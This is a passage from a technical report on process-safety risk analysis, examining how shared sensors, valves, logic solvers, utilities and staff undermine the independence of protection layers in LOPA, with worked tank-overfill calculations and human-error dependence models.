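The assumption that logic solvers rarely fail also matters when several loops could each cause the same accident. Analysts usually add the frequencies of these initiating events to determine how reliable the SIF must be. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024), a poster at an AIChE conference, compares this sum with a fault tree that accounts for the shared solver. It varies the number of loops to find how many an analyst can add before the total becomes unreasonable.

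The poster cites industry experience that logic solvers fail at least 100 times less often than sensors and final elements, so the solver still works in 99 out of 100 loop failures. It argues that the usual rule of adding every loop may therefore be too conservative when the loops share a solver.

That premise supports Approach B but not a much smaller total. Ten loops that each fail 0.1 times a year add up to one failure a year. If the solver causes 1 per cent of each loop's failures, the sum includes the solver's 0.001 failures a year ten times. Counting them once lowers the total from 1 to 0.991. The sum would be badly wrong only if the solver caused most loop failures, and then a second function in the same solver would deserve hardly any credit.

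A long list of loops can also produce an unrealistic result because, as the poster mentions, a high total demand frequency can put the SIF into high demand mode, where the ordinary LOPA multiplication no longer works. Bridges and colleagues place the boundary at two demands per test interval, which 20 loops at 0.1 a year would reach if staff test the SIF annually. Their example is a layer with a PFD of 0.01, an annual test and ten demands a year. Multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the layer fails only about 0.02 times a year and the next demand after each failure causes the accident, so the accident frequency is closer to 0.02. In high demand mode, the analyst should therefore start from the layer's failure rate and ignore the demand frequency.

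### Separate processors and a shared backplane

In 2026, Bridges and colleagues set a stricter condition than Approach B. They count two BPCS loops only if the loops have separate sensors, input cards, processor cards, output cards and final elements. The loops may share only the backplane. Bridges and colleagues present this as a requirement of the updated standards, but clause 9.3.5 leaves the company to judge whether sharing a processor would compromise the claim, and Marszal accepts a shared processor.

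The originators allow two layers to share a backplane. This is compatible with the standard's note on hot backups, which lists the backplane among the components that make a backup dependent on its primary, because the note is about a pair of controllers that also share diagnostics, a transfer mechanism and undetected failures. For two controllers that run different functions in one rack, the test is still whether the backplane compromises the factor of 10 claimed for each. If the backplane contributed 0.0001 to each PFD, the probability of both functions failing would be 0.0101, which is close to the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the two PFDs. However, an analyst cannot use the originators' rule to treat a primary controller and its hot backup as two separate processor cards.

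The disagreement over the processor is the one that affects the result. If a shared processor contributes 0.001 to each PFD, giving each function its own processor lowers the joint probability only from 0.011 to about 0.010. If it contributes 0.01, the joint probability falls from 0.018 to about 0.010, provided that the new card removes the whole shared cause, which a card of the same model with the same firmware would not do. The originators' condition is therefore most useful where a company knows little about its controllers, and is not worth meeting where the company has good evidence that they seldom fail.

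### Field data that would settle the choice

To choose between the approaches on evidence, a company needs to know how often a logic solver is unable to act when a demand arrives, and what share of control-loop failures start in the solver. For every dangerous failure, it would have to record which part failed, how long the failure stayed hidden, and which other functions in the same controller had failed at the same time. The solver's total should include wrong program downloads and bypasses that disabled several functions, even if its hardware was sound, but exclude failures that shut the plant down safely.

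A maintenance log can understate the solver's share of loop failures because it counts each failure once, however many loops it disables. Suppose that a controller runs 50 loops, and its log lists 99 sensor and valve failures for every solver failure. The solver then accounts for 1 per cent of logged failures. But each sensor or valve failure disables one loop, while a solver failure disables all 50, so the solver accounts for 50 of every 149 loop failures, or about a third. That share is high enough to make Approach A the better estimate, although the log appears to support Approach B. The 1 per cent figure in the 2024 poster avoids this error if it compares the failure rate of one solver with that of one sensor or valve.

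A company needs more data to demonstrate a smaller contribution from the solver. Approach B's estimate is too low by a factor of two when the solver contributes about 0.012 to each PFD. With annual tests, that corresponds to one hidden solver failure in about 42 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the contribution is smaller, a company would need about 125 controller-years without such a failure. A site with ten controllers could collect them in 12 or 13 years. Demonstrating a contribution below 0.001 would take about 1,500 controller-years, which requires records from many sites. Testing more functions on each controller does not reduce the time needed, because all the functions depend on the same solver.

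Bridges and colleagues have seen site staff claim better reliability for BPCS loops than the published values, based on perhaps 20 years of operation. Some of these staff leave out components of the loop, or failures that someone found and corrected before they caused trouble. If a technician restarts a failed controller, the failure may never be recorded, although none of the controller's functions would have worked if the feed pump had stopped before the restart.

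## Engineering analyses of shared sensors, valves and utilities

A LOPA worksheet lists each layer on one line, such as "high-level alarm" or "high-level trip". The line doesn't show which pipe connection the sensor uses or where the valve gets its air, so layers that look separate on the worksheet may share both. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent*, a conference paper, calls such layers "almost" independent. Analysts can find most of the shared parts on other drawings. They then have to work out how much protection each one removes, which ranges from almost none to nearly all.

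### Finding what the layers share

The most useful drawing is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Loop diagrams trace the wiring of each instrument. Neither covers everything:

| Shared part | Drawing or question that reveals it | Does its loss fail safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | P&ID and loop diagrams | No, if it sticks at a reading that looks safe |
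| Process connection | P&ID, then a walk round the vessel | No. A closed or plugged connection can trap the old reading |
| Valve for control and shutdown | P&ID, and the chart of which valves each trip moves | No, if it sticks in the position that causes the hazard |
| Instrument air | Air distribution drawing and each valve's data sheet | Yes, if a spring moves the valve to its safe position. No, if the valve needs air to get there |
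| Electric power | Electrical single-line diagram | Yes, for trips that act when they lose power. No, for trips that need power, or for alarm displays without a backup |
| Cooling water | Utility flow diagram. "What else overheats?" | Usually not. Several units may need protection at once |
| Flare header | Relief system drawing. "Which other relief valves open in the same event?" | No. Pressure in the header reduces the flow through every relief valve |
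| Fluid that plugs sensors and relief valves | Inspection records. "What does this fluid leave behind?" | No. Both can look normal until a demand |
| Location | Site plan. "What would one fire or flood reach?" | Only if damaged cables and air lines send the valves to their safe positions |

Separate transmitters may share a process connection, which is easy to overlook. Two level transmitters are often mounted on one bridle, a vertical pipe beside the vessel, and a single closed isolation valve can cut both off from the liquid. Process Improvement Institute therefore counts bridles, taps and impulse lines (the narrow pipes that carry pressure to a sensor) as part of the control loop.

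Fail-safe design protects better against the loss of a utility than against its contamination. Air pressure may hold a shut-off valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails. But dirt or ice in the air can block the vent through which the air must escape, and then the valve stays open when it should close, even though the supply pressure is normal.

For parts that do not fail safe when they lose power, IEC requires the plant to detect broken circuits and loss of power, and to provide a backup supply, such as a battery. An analyst should still check whether two layers depend on the same battery.

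Utilities can also depend on one another. Electric pumps often circulate the cooling water, which may cool the air compressors, so a power cut can also stop the cooling water and compressed air. A site-wide cooling failure may open many relief valves into the flare header at once. A PFD of 0.01 for one of those valves is reasonable only if the header can take the combined flow.

### An alarm that reads the failed gauge

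The petrol tank shows what a shared sensor does to the numbers. Its control loop fails 0.1 times a year, the alarm has a PFD of 0.1 and the trip has a PFD of 0.01, which gives 0.0001 overfills a year. Now suppose that the alarm reads the loop's gauge, while the trip keeps its own level switch. If $g$ is the fraction of loop failures that start in the gauge, the alarm is useless in that fraction and works normally in the rest:

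$$f = 0.1 \times [g + (1 - g) \times 0.1] \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \times (1 + 9g)$$

If every loop failure is a gauge failure, the tank overfills 0.001 times a year, ten times the original estimate. If gauges cause half of the loop failures, a share assumed here for illustration, the frequency is 0.00055 a year, or about once in 1,800 years. The original estimate doubles when gauges cause one loop failure in nine, so the analyst can ignore their share only if it is small.

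Valves probably cause a large share of loop failures. Coleman reports in *Safety-Instrumented Systems* that final elements can cause half or more of SIS failures. That figure may not apply to control loops, because a shut-off valve can sit still for months while a control valve moves all day. A plant's own records are a better source if they include which part of the loop failed.

The company can handle this case within LOPA. It writes one scenario for gauge failures, with no credit for the alarm, and another for valve failures, with full credit, then adds the results. If it can't justify how it splits the failures between the two scenarios, it has to assume that $g$ is 1.

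### Clause 11.2.10

Sharing a device with the trip is more serious. Under clause 11.2.10 of IEC 61511-1, a device that performs part of a SIF may not also serve basic process control if its failure would make the control function fail and so cause a demand on that SIF, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. IEC explains in a note that this sharing introduces a new risk, because the failure immediately creates a demand to which the SIS may be unable to respond. The note gives sensors and valves as the usual examples.

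Whether a valve meets the clause depends on what its failure causes, so the same valve can meet it for one SIF but not for another. For example, a SIF may close a fired heater's fuel valve to protect the tubes when the feed pump stops. The valve did not cause that demand, so the clause allows the control system to use it as well. But if the valve sticks wide open, the tubes overheat, and a high-temperature SIF that relies on the same valve cannot cut off the fuel.

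In *Control Valves in Process Safety Applications*, Cahill reports how Riyaz Ali, his colleague at the valve maker Emerson, interprets the clause. If no failure of the control valve can place a demand on any SIF, the company may share the valve with a SIF without further analysis. If a failure could place a demand only on another SIF, the company must analyse the sharing in detail. If a failure would place a demand on the SIF that uses the valve, the valve must not be that function's only final element. The last rule is stricter than the clause, under which the company could still try to justify the arrangement.

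Under IEC's guidance, the analysis must show that the dangerous failure rate of the shared device, multiplied by the PFDs of the other independent layers, meets the company's risk target. The SIF gets no credit in this calculation.

Suppose the tank's trip closes the same inlet valve as the control loop, and the only other layer is the alarm, with its own gauge and a PFD of 0.1. To meet a target of 0.0001 overfills a year, the valve could stick open at most 0.001 times a year, even if nothing else caused an overfill. If half of the loop's failures are valve failures, the valve sticks open 0.05 times a year, 50 times too often. The guidance allows for diagnostics that lower the dangerous failure rate, provided the SIS can still make the process safe in time, but describes this as difficult in practice even for SIL 1.

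### The argument over one valve for control and shutdown

With the same assumption that half of loop failures start in the gauge and half in the valve, the tank gives these results:

| Arrangement | Overfills per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm reads the control gauge | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
| Trip closes the control valve | 0.0051 | 200 years |
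| Both | 0.0055 | 180 years |
| Both, and the operator can stop the flow only with that valve | 0.05 | 20 years |

Sharing the valve increases risk more than sharing the gauge because it removes a layer with a risk reduction factor of 100 instead of 10. In the last row, a stuck valve defeats every layer, even though the alarm sounds correctly. The operator needs another way to stop the flow, such as asking the pipeline company to shut down its pumps.

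One argument for sharing is that the plant buys and maintains one valve instead of two. Coleman, who also works for Emerson, adds that a control valve is essentially self-testing because it has to keep moving in normal operation. This is an advantage over a shut-off valve that might seize unnoticed between annual tests. But throttling between 40 and 60 per cent open shows only that the valve can move within that range. The tank's inlet valve does close fully at the end of each transfer, but if it sticks then, the tank is already full. Coleman accepts this limit and would not let a valve protect against a hazard it can cause.

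Process Improvement Institute rules out the sharing altogether in a LOPA if the valve belongs to the loop whose failure starts the scenario. It lists ways in which the valve could fail both systems:

- It spends nearly all its time fully open and seizes there.
- Scale or a fragment of a broken filter jams it.
- Somebody leaves it in manual at the local control station.
- Somebody locks it open to test the rest of the loop, for instance with a nut on the stem, and forgets to release it.

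The consultancy knows of reputable chemical companies that share valves anyway. They fit a separate solenoid valve that lets the SIS vent the air from the actuator and close the valve regardless of the control system's output. They justify the design with a fault tree. The solenoid bypasses a faulty controller or positioner (the device that sets the valve's opening), but it can't free a jammed valve.

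If four-fifths of the tank valve's failures are in the positioner or its air signal, the solenoid reduces overfills from 0.0051 to about 0.0011 a year. This is still 11 times the target because the valve itself sticks open 0.01 times a year, leaving only the alarm as protection.

A second valve solves more of the problem. In one arrangement that Coleman describes, the SIS closes both the control valve and a dedicated shut-off valve in series with it. The dedicated valve can still stop the flow if the control valve sticks open, and either valve is enough if something else causes the demand. This arrangement requires more equipment and causes more unwanted shutdowns. Engineers also have to consider whether the same debris could jam both valves.

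Sharing a control valve is therefore defensible when its failure cannot cause the hazard, or when a separate valve is reliable enough to meet the target alone if it does. In both cases, the SIS command has to override the control system at the actuator, and any analysis has to include the ways people can disable the valve. A company that relies on one valve and a solenoid needs evidence that the valve very rarely sticks, which few plants are likely to have.

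### Sensors that serve both systems

*Evaluating non‐independent protection layers* (Stack, 2009) uses fault trees to argue that a BPCS and SIS with shared inputs and outputs can perform better overall than a pair with dedicated ones. Sharing sensors can prevent some demands on the SIS. In one arrangement described in IEC's guidance, the SIS has three sensors, and the control system also receives their signals through isolators and uses the middle value. The control loop then no longer acts on a false reading from one faulty sensor.

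Suppose each transmitter sticks at a low reading 0.05 times a year, and the rest of the trip has a PFD of 0.01. If the control loop has its own transmitter, that transmitter's failures place 0.05 demands a year on the trip, and the trip fails on at least 0.0005 demands a year.

If control and trip both use the middle of three transmitters, an alarm can compare the readings, and staff can replace a stuck transmitter within, say, three days. A second one has to stick during those three days to cause a demand. That happens about 0.00012 times a year:

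$$3 \times 0.05 \times (2 \times 0.05 \times 3/365) \approx 0.00012$$

Every such demand also defeats the trip, but the total is still about a quarter of 0.0005. If a technician miscalibrates all three transmitters in the same way once in 1,000 years, this adds 0.001 accidents a year to the shared design, making it worse than the dedicated one unless the dedicated transmitters are exposed to the same error. Stack's claim is therefore plausible for sensors when the plant compares the readings continuously and keeps common causes of failure very rare. It is much harder to apply to a single valve, because the plant has nothing to compare it with.

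*Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (CEP Magazine, 2024) describes a butane sphere whose two level transmitters serve the control system, the alarms and the SIS during batch filling. LOPA would not allow credit for the shared equipment, while a fault tree can credit the cases in which one transmitter fails and the other still works.

### One function counted as two

Some organisations create the opposite problem by splitting a single SIF into two on paper. Bridges and colleagues observed this in a function with two sensors, one logic solver and two valves.

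The size of the error depends on the parts. The table uses illustrative PFDs and assumes that 10 per cent of sensor failures affect both sensors, and likewise for the valves:

| | Ordinary parts | Parts ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Logic solver | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Each valve | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Each half, treated as a separate SIF | 0.050 | 0.0051 |
| Product of the two halves | 0.0025 | 0.000026 |
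| PFD of the actual SIF | 0.0071 | 0.00061 |
| Actual PFD divided by product | 2.8 | 23.5 |

With ordinary parts, it is mainly common-cause failures, not the shared logic solver, that make the split into two SIFs too optimistic. Without those failures, the actual PFD would be about 0.0023, slightly lower than the product of the two SIFs' PFDs, because either sensor can close either valve and the two-SIF version ignores that. With better parts, the solver alone would make the actual PFD about four times the product. Two SIL 2 halves would then appear to reach SIL 4, although the real function is SIL 3.

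ABB's *Beyond LOPA* describes a similar flaw in a study for a British pharmaceutical manufacturer. An outside firm had assessed a batch reactor with a runaway hazard and assumed independence that did not exist. It claimed a combined performance well beyond SIL 4 for two instrumented functions, which two functions with PFDs of 0.001 would be enough to give. The firm also did not examine the phases of the batch separately, although each has its own causes of failure. The regulator's inspector spotted the inflated claim, and the site hired ABB to redo the analysis.

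### Modelling the shared parts

ABB first defined the accident and used a demand tree to find everything that could start it. It then built a fault tree for each cause and linked the trees to calculate the frequency of a runaway. The linking matters because multiplying the results of separate trees, each with its own copy of a shared valve, would repeat LOPA's mistake of treating failures of that valve as independent.

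*Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers*, presented at an AIChE conference in 2018, applies a similar method to another batch reactor. The study starts with a LOPA to identify the shared components, then builds a logic model that includes them and the common causes. The model treats the BPCS loop and the SIS loop as one "meta-function" because their separate PFDs would not show how often they fail together.

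The study calculates the PFD of the SIS and the meta-function, and how often the SIS loop, the BPCS loop and the meta-function would shut the plant down unnecessarily. It examines the effects of sensor voting, common-cause fractions and final-element testing, and produces test intervals that meet both the PFD target and the false-trip target. A plant may therefore be able to keep an old design with shared parts by testing it more often, which can be cheaper than adding hardware. However, more testing helps only against faults that the tests reveal, and each test could leave a valve in the wrong position.

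*Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) applies a coupled model to a long-distance gas pipeline, using event trees for the accident sequence and fault trees for the protection layers. It distinguishes layers that share a component from "pseudo-independent" layers, which have separate components but can fail from a common cause. This distinction is useful because an analyst can find a shared component on a drawing but has to estimate a common cause from experience.

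### Common elements in the draft of IEC 61508-6

IEC 61508-6 explains how to apply the general functional safety standard. The committee draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a section on determining SILs for systems with common functional elements. The section is in annex B, which gives examples of how to calculate the probability of hardware failure.

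The annex section distinguishes redundant channels from multiple protection layers and draws a separate fault tree for each. It then classifies safety-related systems by how independent they are and works through an example of layers with common elements, in which a two-legged nursing robot could collide with somebody. A process engineer would have to adapt the example to tanks and reactors. The annex is informative, so following it is not mandatory.

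The new edition was close to publication at the end of 2026. IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November but still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The catalogue's list of significant changes includes new common-cause methods and guidance on estimating failure rates from field data, but not the section on common elements. Until IEC publishes the edition, the draft's classification is not settled guidance that companies can cite.

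### Failures the models leave out

A fault tree handles a shared valve correctly only if it includes every important way the valve can fail. Human errors are the easiest to omit, and a tree built only from equipment failure rates would leave them out. Suppose staff leave the tank's shared inlet valve locked open after a test once in 20 years. On the next transfer, neither the control loop nor the trip can close it, so the tank relies on the alarm. This error adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 overfills a year, 50 times the target.

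Process Improvement Institute believes that nearly everyone who attempts this part of a fault tree gets it wrong. Some analysts, for example, assume that writing a procedure eliminates the error. The institute also doubts that companies can control such errors for the life of a plant. Stack, however, thinks companies can manage the maintenance and operating problems of shared systems well enough to preserve the advantage of those systems. In the tank calculation, even one forgotten lock in 20 years is far too many, which is a reason for caution about sharing valves. A company that wants to share a valve could check how often its staff have found existing control valves locked or left in manual.

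Analysts also tend to model a utility as either present or absent. Low air pressure can make a valve move too slowly to stop the accident, and a fault tree whose only air-supply event is "air fails" omits this failure.

Equipment data can also be misleading if they don't account for the process fluid. Bridges and colleagues point out that a relief valve's reliability in clean gas is very different from its reliability in acid or in olefins, some of which can form polymer. If the same fluid also plugs the sensor connections, the model should include a rate for the valve and sensor failing together. A generic database of single-component failures doesn't contain that rate, so the plant has to estimate it from what its technicians find when they open the equipment.

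## Plant records and human-error studies on organizational common causes

Two layers can have separate sensors, valves and power supplies and still depend on the same people. The engineer who specified a petrol tank's alarm may also have specified its trip. One technician may calibrate both, and one manager may decide how often to test them. A piping drawing doesn't show any of this, so an analyst has to look for it in maintenance records and studies of human error.

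### How the same people defeat separate layers

Calibration is the most direct route to a common-cause failure. A technician who uses a faulty reference gauge or misunderstands the procedure will probably make the same mistake on every instrument he or she calibrates that day. If both the tank's level instruments then read low, the alarm and the trip will both activate too late.

Protection layers can fail together when they depend on the same operators' understanding of what is happening. Operators who have decided that the level gauge is faulty may also dismiss the high-level alarm, and then a second alarm on another instrument. Plants rarely know how likely this is. Bridges and colleagues find that most companies test their instruments but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

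One management decision can also postpone the tests of many layers. H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, describes a plant where an internal audit found dozens of missed maintenance tasks, including inspections of pressure vessels, storage tanks and piping, and work on relief valves. A site procedure allowed the maintenance manager to approve extensions, and some had been open for more than a year. The monthly figure for overdue work excluded the extended tasks, so it didn't reveal the delays. This single case doesn't show how common such deferrals are. But if a plant doubles the test interval for a relief valve and a trip, each PFD roughly doubles and the probability that both fail rises about fourfold, while the LOPA still contains the old values.

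A mistaken belief about the hazard can make the layers inadequate from the design stage. Bridges and colleagues give the example of the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded. Before then, most LOPA analysts would have expected a pool fire inside the bund, because people in the industry thought that petrol did not easily explode. They would have seen no need for some of the layers that companies now think necessary. Proof tests cannot reveal this error, because every layer works as its designers specified.

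### The work-group rule

For operators, LOPA relies on the rule that a work group may appear only once in a scenario. The group can be a shift, or a combined team of operators and maintenance staff working on running equipment. Analysts still sometimes break the rule by assigning the second response to another member of the same group. Bridges and colleagues partly blame the 2001 textbook, which was unclear about the rule, and consider the 2015 CCPS guidelines clearer.

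The rule amounts to assuming that if the group's first action fails, its second will fail too. Human-reliability analysts have a less drastic method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued a draft of the THERP handbook in 1980, with a chapter on dependence between tasks. The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one, which can be written as

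$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1 - a)\,k$$

Here $k$ is the error probability of the second action taken alone, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that two alarms call for two separate responses, each with an error probability of 0.1:

| Dependence | Weight, $a$ | Second response fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
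| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An analyst who follows the work-group rule enters 0.1 for the pair, and one who counts both responses enters 0.01. The rule's value is more accurate if the weight is above about 0.24, which is between moderate and high dependence. At low dependence, it overstates the pair's probability of failure about sevenfold.

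THERP analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, location and time. Two operators at one console, answering alarms from one tank within a few minutes, are close in all three respects, which supports the rule. The rule has less support when the second response comes from a pipeline company's control room 100 kilometres away, but those people are not in the same work group anyway.

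The equation also implies that, after the first person's error, the second person's probability of failure cannot fall below $a$, even if the second person never makes a mistake when working alone. A second check therefore reduces risk by a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence. At high dependence, better training for the checker hardly helps. Cutting $k$ from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the conditional probability of failure only from 0.55 to 0.50, whereas keeping $k$ at 0.1 and giving the check to someone with low dependence on the first person lowers it to 0.145.

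### How good the THERP weights are

According to Yang and Park, the handbook assigned the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments in which students started up a simulated nuclear reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For a pair of actions, they counted how many participants failed the first and how many of those also failed the second. They assumed an error probability of 0.001 for an action without any dependence. The eight pairs they tabulate have weights from 20 to 100 per cent, well above THERP's 5 per cent for low dependence.

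These figures probably exaggerate dependence. At least one student failed both actions in each of the eight pairs, so pairs with no joint failures are missing. With at most 16 students per pair, a single joint failure gives a weight of at least 6 per cent, so the experiment could not have detected low dependence. One of the two values of 100 per cent comes from a single student. The experiment also followed one person through successive actions, and the actions of two people on a shift may be less dependent on each other. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding data.

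In their regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display. If that result holds up, two alarms on one screen provide less protection than two alarms in different places, even with the same operator.

The NRC has since developed another dependence model, in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the later action. The result includes an explanation of which factors raised the error probability, so a reviewer can check the reasoning. This model takes far more work than a LOPA normally allows. The work-group rule remains sensible for LOPA because nobody has a well-measured weight to replace it.

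### Calibration errors in nuclear plant records

The work-group rule does little to address technicians' errors. A LOPA worksheet may list the operator who answers an alarm, but it doesn't list the technician who calibrated the sensor. If the rule covered everyone who works on a layer, a site with one instrument workshop could count only one instrumented layer in each scenario. Analysts instead account for calibration errors in each layer's PFD, which doesn't show whether errors in different layers coincide.

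Nuclear plants provide some evidence on this, because their technicians often calibrate several identical instrument channels in turn. Jens Rasmussen reviewed incident reports that US plants had sent to the NRC and found 111 errors in calibration, setting and testing. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, list how many channels each error affected:

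| Channels affected | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 17 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 111 errors, about one in seven, involved multiple channels. If technicians' errors on different channels were independent and each had a probability of around 0.01, errors affecting more than one channel would be much rarer.

Samanta and Mitra model the technician calibrating a row of channels in order. An error on the first channel makes an error on the second more likely, and two errors in succession make a third more likely still. After a correct calibration, the earlier errors no longer raise the chance of another. In most hardware failures, any component can affect any other, but in this model an error on the last channel has no later channel to affect. For two channels, their equation is identical to the THERP equation, with a "dependence factor" as the weight.

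The reported weight for three channels, 0.30, doesn't fit the data. With it, the model predicts about 77 single, 15 double and 5 triple errors, but the records contain 95, 11 and 2. A weight of 0.17 reproduces all three numbers almost exactly. The discrepancy comes from an algebra error that made the constant in the final equation −0.205 when it should be about −0.078. The corrected weight is close to 0.14, THERP's value for moderate dependence, and mildly supports that value, which had no documented basis.

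The records contain no count of correct calibrations, so Samanta and Mitra assumed an error probability of 0.01 per channel. This assumption has little effect on the weight, which would be 0.18 with a probability of 0.001. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because technicians correct many errors on the spot without reporting them. Plants may also have been more likely to report an error that disabled several channels, which would make the weight too high. On the other hand, the three-channel calculation leaves out the three errors that affected four or more channels, and a designer should worry about these most.

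Suppose the weight of 0.17 applies to the petrol tank, where one technician calibrates the alarm and the trip on the same visit. The technician makes a dangerous error on an instrument once in 200 calibrations. After an error on the first instrument, the probability of an error on the second is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.005, or about 0.17, so the probability that both are wrong is 0.0009. Adding this as a shared cause raises the probability that both layers fail from 0.001 to about 0.0018, and the tank overfills nearly twice as often as the LOPA predicts. The two instruments are different types, so the true weight may be lower than it was for identical nuclear channels.

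Samanta and Mitra conclude that reducing errors is often better than adding redundancy. If calibration errors are independent, two channels with an error probability of 0.001 each and three channels with 0.01 each both have a one-in-a-million probability of failing completely. With a dependence weight of 0.17, that probability rises to 0.00017 for the two channels and 0.00057 for the three. For a plant with a single instrument workshop, an independent check of each calibration could be worth more than a third layer.

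### Relief valves and their block valves

The best-known plant data on human error in LOPA come from the company studies behind CCPS's PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary tagged block valves. The main weakness of the layer was sometimes a block valve wrongly left closed, which had a probability of 0.01 to 0.04.

Bridges was the main author of the 2015 guidelines until 2012. He and his colleagues describe the figures as data from industrial plants of all types, but they don't give the number of companies, valves or inspections, or explain how the valves were chosen. The ranges are therefore their summary of private studies they had seen, and a reader cannot calculate a margin of error. A committee still made its published values less favourable because of these ranges. It also decided that 0.01 was a more likely PFD for the relief valve itself than the 0.001 in the 2001 textbook's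 example table.

Some of the valve's own failures begin in the workshop. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) confirms that some relief valves are already stuck shut when staff install or reinstall them. The usual PFD formula misses these failures because it assumes that a device works immediately after its test. More frequent overhauls would not remove them and could give workshop staff more chances to cause them.

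For independence, the important point is that the same staff operate all the block valves under the same procedure. Bridges and colleagues mention a PFD of 0.001 for two full-size relief valves on one vessel. Suppose that each has its own block valve, which staff leave closed with a probability of 0.02. The probability that both are closed depends on the THERP level:

| Dependence between the two errors | Both block valves closed |
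|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0004 |
| Low | 0.0014 |
| Moderate | 0.0032 |
| High | 0.010 |

Even at low dependence, closed block valves alone give a higher probability of failure than the figure for the whole pair of relief valves. At high dependence, adding the second relief valve only halves the risk from closed block valves.

A car seal, the usual safeguard, is a metal or plastic loop that somebody has to cut before closing the valve. CCPS's *Temporary Isolation of Relief Devices* discourages car seals on relief-device isolation valves, sets keyed locks as the minimum and prefers captive-key systems, which physically prevent closure until the other valves are in the right positions. Captive keys also reduce the dependence, because they work the same way whichever crew is on shift. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes one such error at Goodyear's Houston plant in 2008. Workers closed an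 isolation valve to replace a rupture disk below a relief valve, and nobody reopened it. The heat exchanger that the relief valve protected ruptured and killed a worker.

### The proposed floor of 0.0001 a year

Bridges and colleagues conclude from this that any calculated accident frequency below 0.0001 a year is "meaningless and not supportable", because errors by the people who operate and maintain all the layers will probably outweigh all other causes at that level. The tank in the first worked example is exactly at this limit. The typical targets that Kenexis teaches for fatal accidents are 10 to 100 times lower.

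Bridges and colleagues mainly argue that LOPA's inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten, will tend to drift in the same direction, because one management system controls the reliability of both the equipment and the people. Analysts therefore can't rely on high and low inputs to cancel in the product, as they often hope. With three such inputs, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 50 if the errors are independent and by a factor of 1,000 if all three drift together.

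This argument seems right, and it undermines their recommendation to write a LOPA result as a power of ten with an uncertainty of one power either way. By their reasoning, that would be correct only if the errors offset each other perfectly.

They also point out that nobody can check such low frequencies against experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scenario occurs less than once in 10,000 years, an industry needs about 30,000 tank-years of operation without it. A thousand tanks would take 30 years to accumulate that much, and they would have to stay comparable throughout.

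The originators also draw a comparison with nuclear power, stating that licensees had to prove a core-meltdown frequency of one in a million per reactor per year, but that eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years give a frequency roughly 1,000 times higher. They cite no source for the licensing requirement or the count, and they say three of the eight meltdowns were never published. The comparison should not be relied on without better evidence. Even an accurate count would not show that shared management caused the excess, since accident scenarios the analysts missed would have the same effect.

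The remaining evidence, the drift argument and the plant records, supports a limit on the combined PFD of layers that the same people look after, rather than on the accident frequency. For an initiating event that occurs 0.1 times a year, an accident-frequency floor of 0.0001 a year means that one organisational cause disables all the layers on at least one demand in 1,000. The tank calculation gave almost that figure, 0.0009, for calibration alone. But if the initiating event occurs only once in 1,000 years, the same shared cause gives an accident frequency of once in a million years, well below the proposed floor. Many nuclear analysts already apply a similar limit to human actions. When their methods give a very low probability that a crew fails at a whole series of actions, they substitute a minimum value, because the methods may not capture every important cause of dependence.

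A floor would be a problem for companies whose targets are below it, because no number of extra layers could meet those targets on paper. Bridges and colleagues partly resolve this by explaining that most companies set their targets by running LOPA or a similar method on scenarios that experts already considered well protected. A target of one in a million then means "about as many layers as experts thought enough", and the optimism in the target partly offsets the optimism in the study. On this reading, LOPA can still rank one design against another, as its originators intend, but it cannot predict how often accidents will happen.

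### Whether site data already include management quality

A company with good test records can argue that its own PFDs already account for its management, because they include failures caused by its technicians' poor calibration or its workshop's poor reassembly of valves. CCPS's published values also come with conditions, and AIChE describes the 2015 guidelines as covering the management systems a site needs to support their use.

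The reply is partly correct. Measuring PFDs at the site removes the uncertainty about whether the site is good or bad, which caused the dependence in the earlier calculation of shared quality. The originators' drift argument is then weaker, because the company is no longer estimating all its inputs from the same table. But many companies don't measure their PFDs. Bridges and colleagues see a major problem in users picking values from a list without validating them at the site or maintaining the equipment well enough to achieve them.

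Even good records for each layer can't show whether the layers fail together. Suppose staff test two layers together 100 times and each fails once. The estimated probability of a joint failure is 0.01 if both failures occurred in the same test, but it could be 0.0001 if they occurred in different tests. Each layer's PFD is 0.01 in both cases, so a company that keeps only PFDs loses the information it needs to tell them apart.

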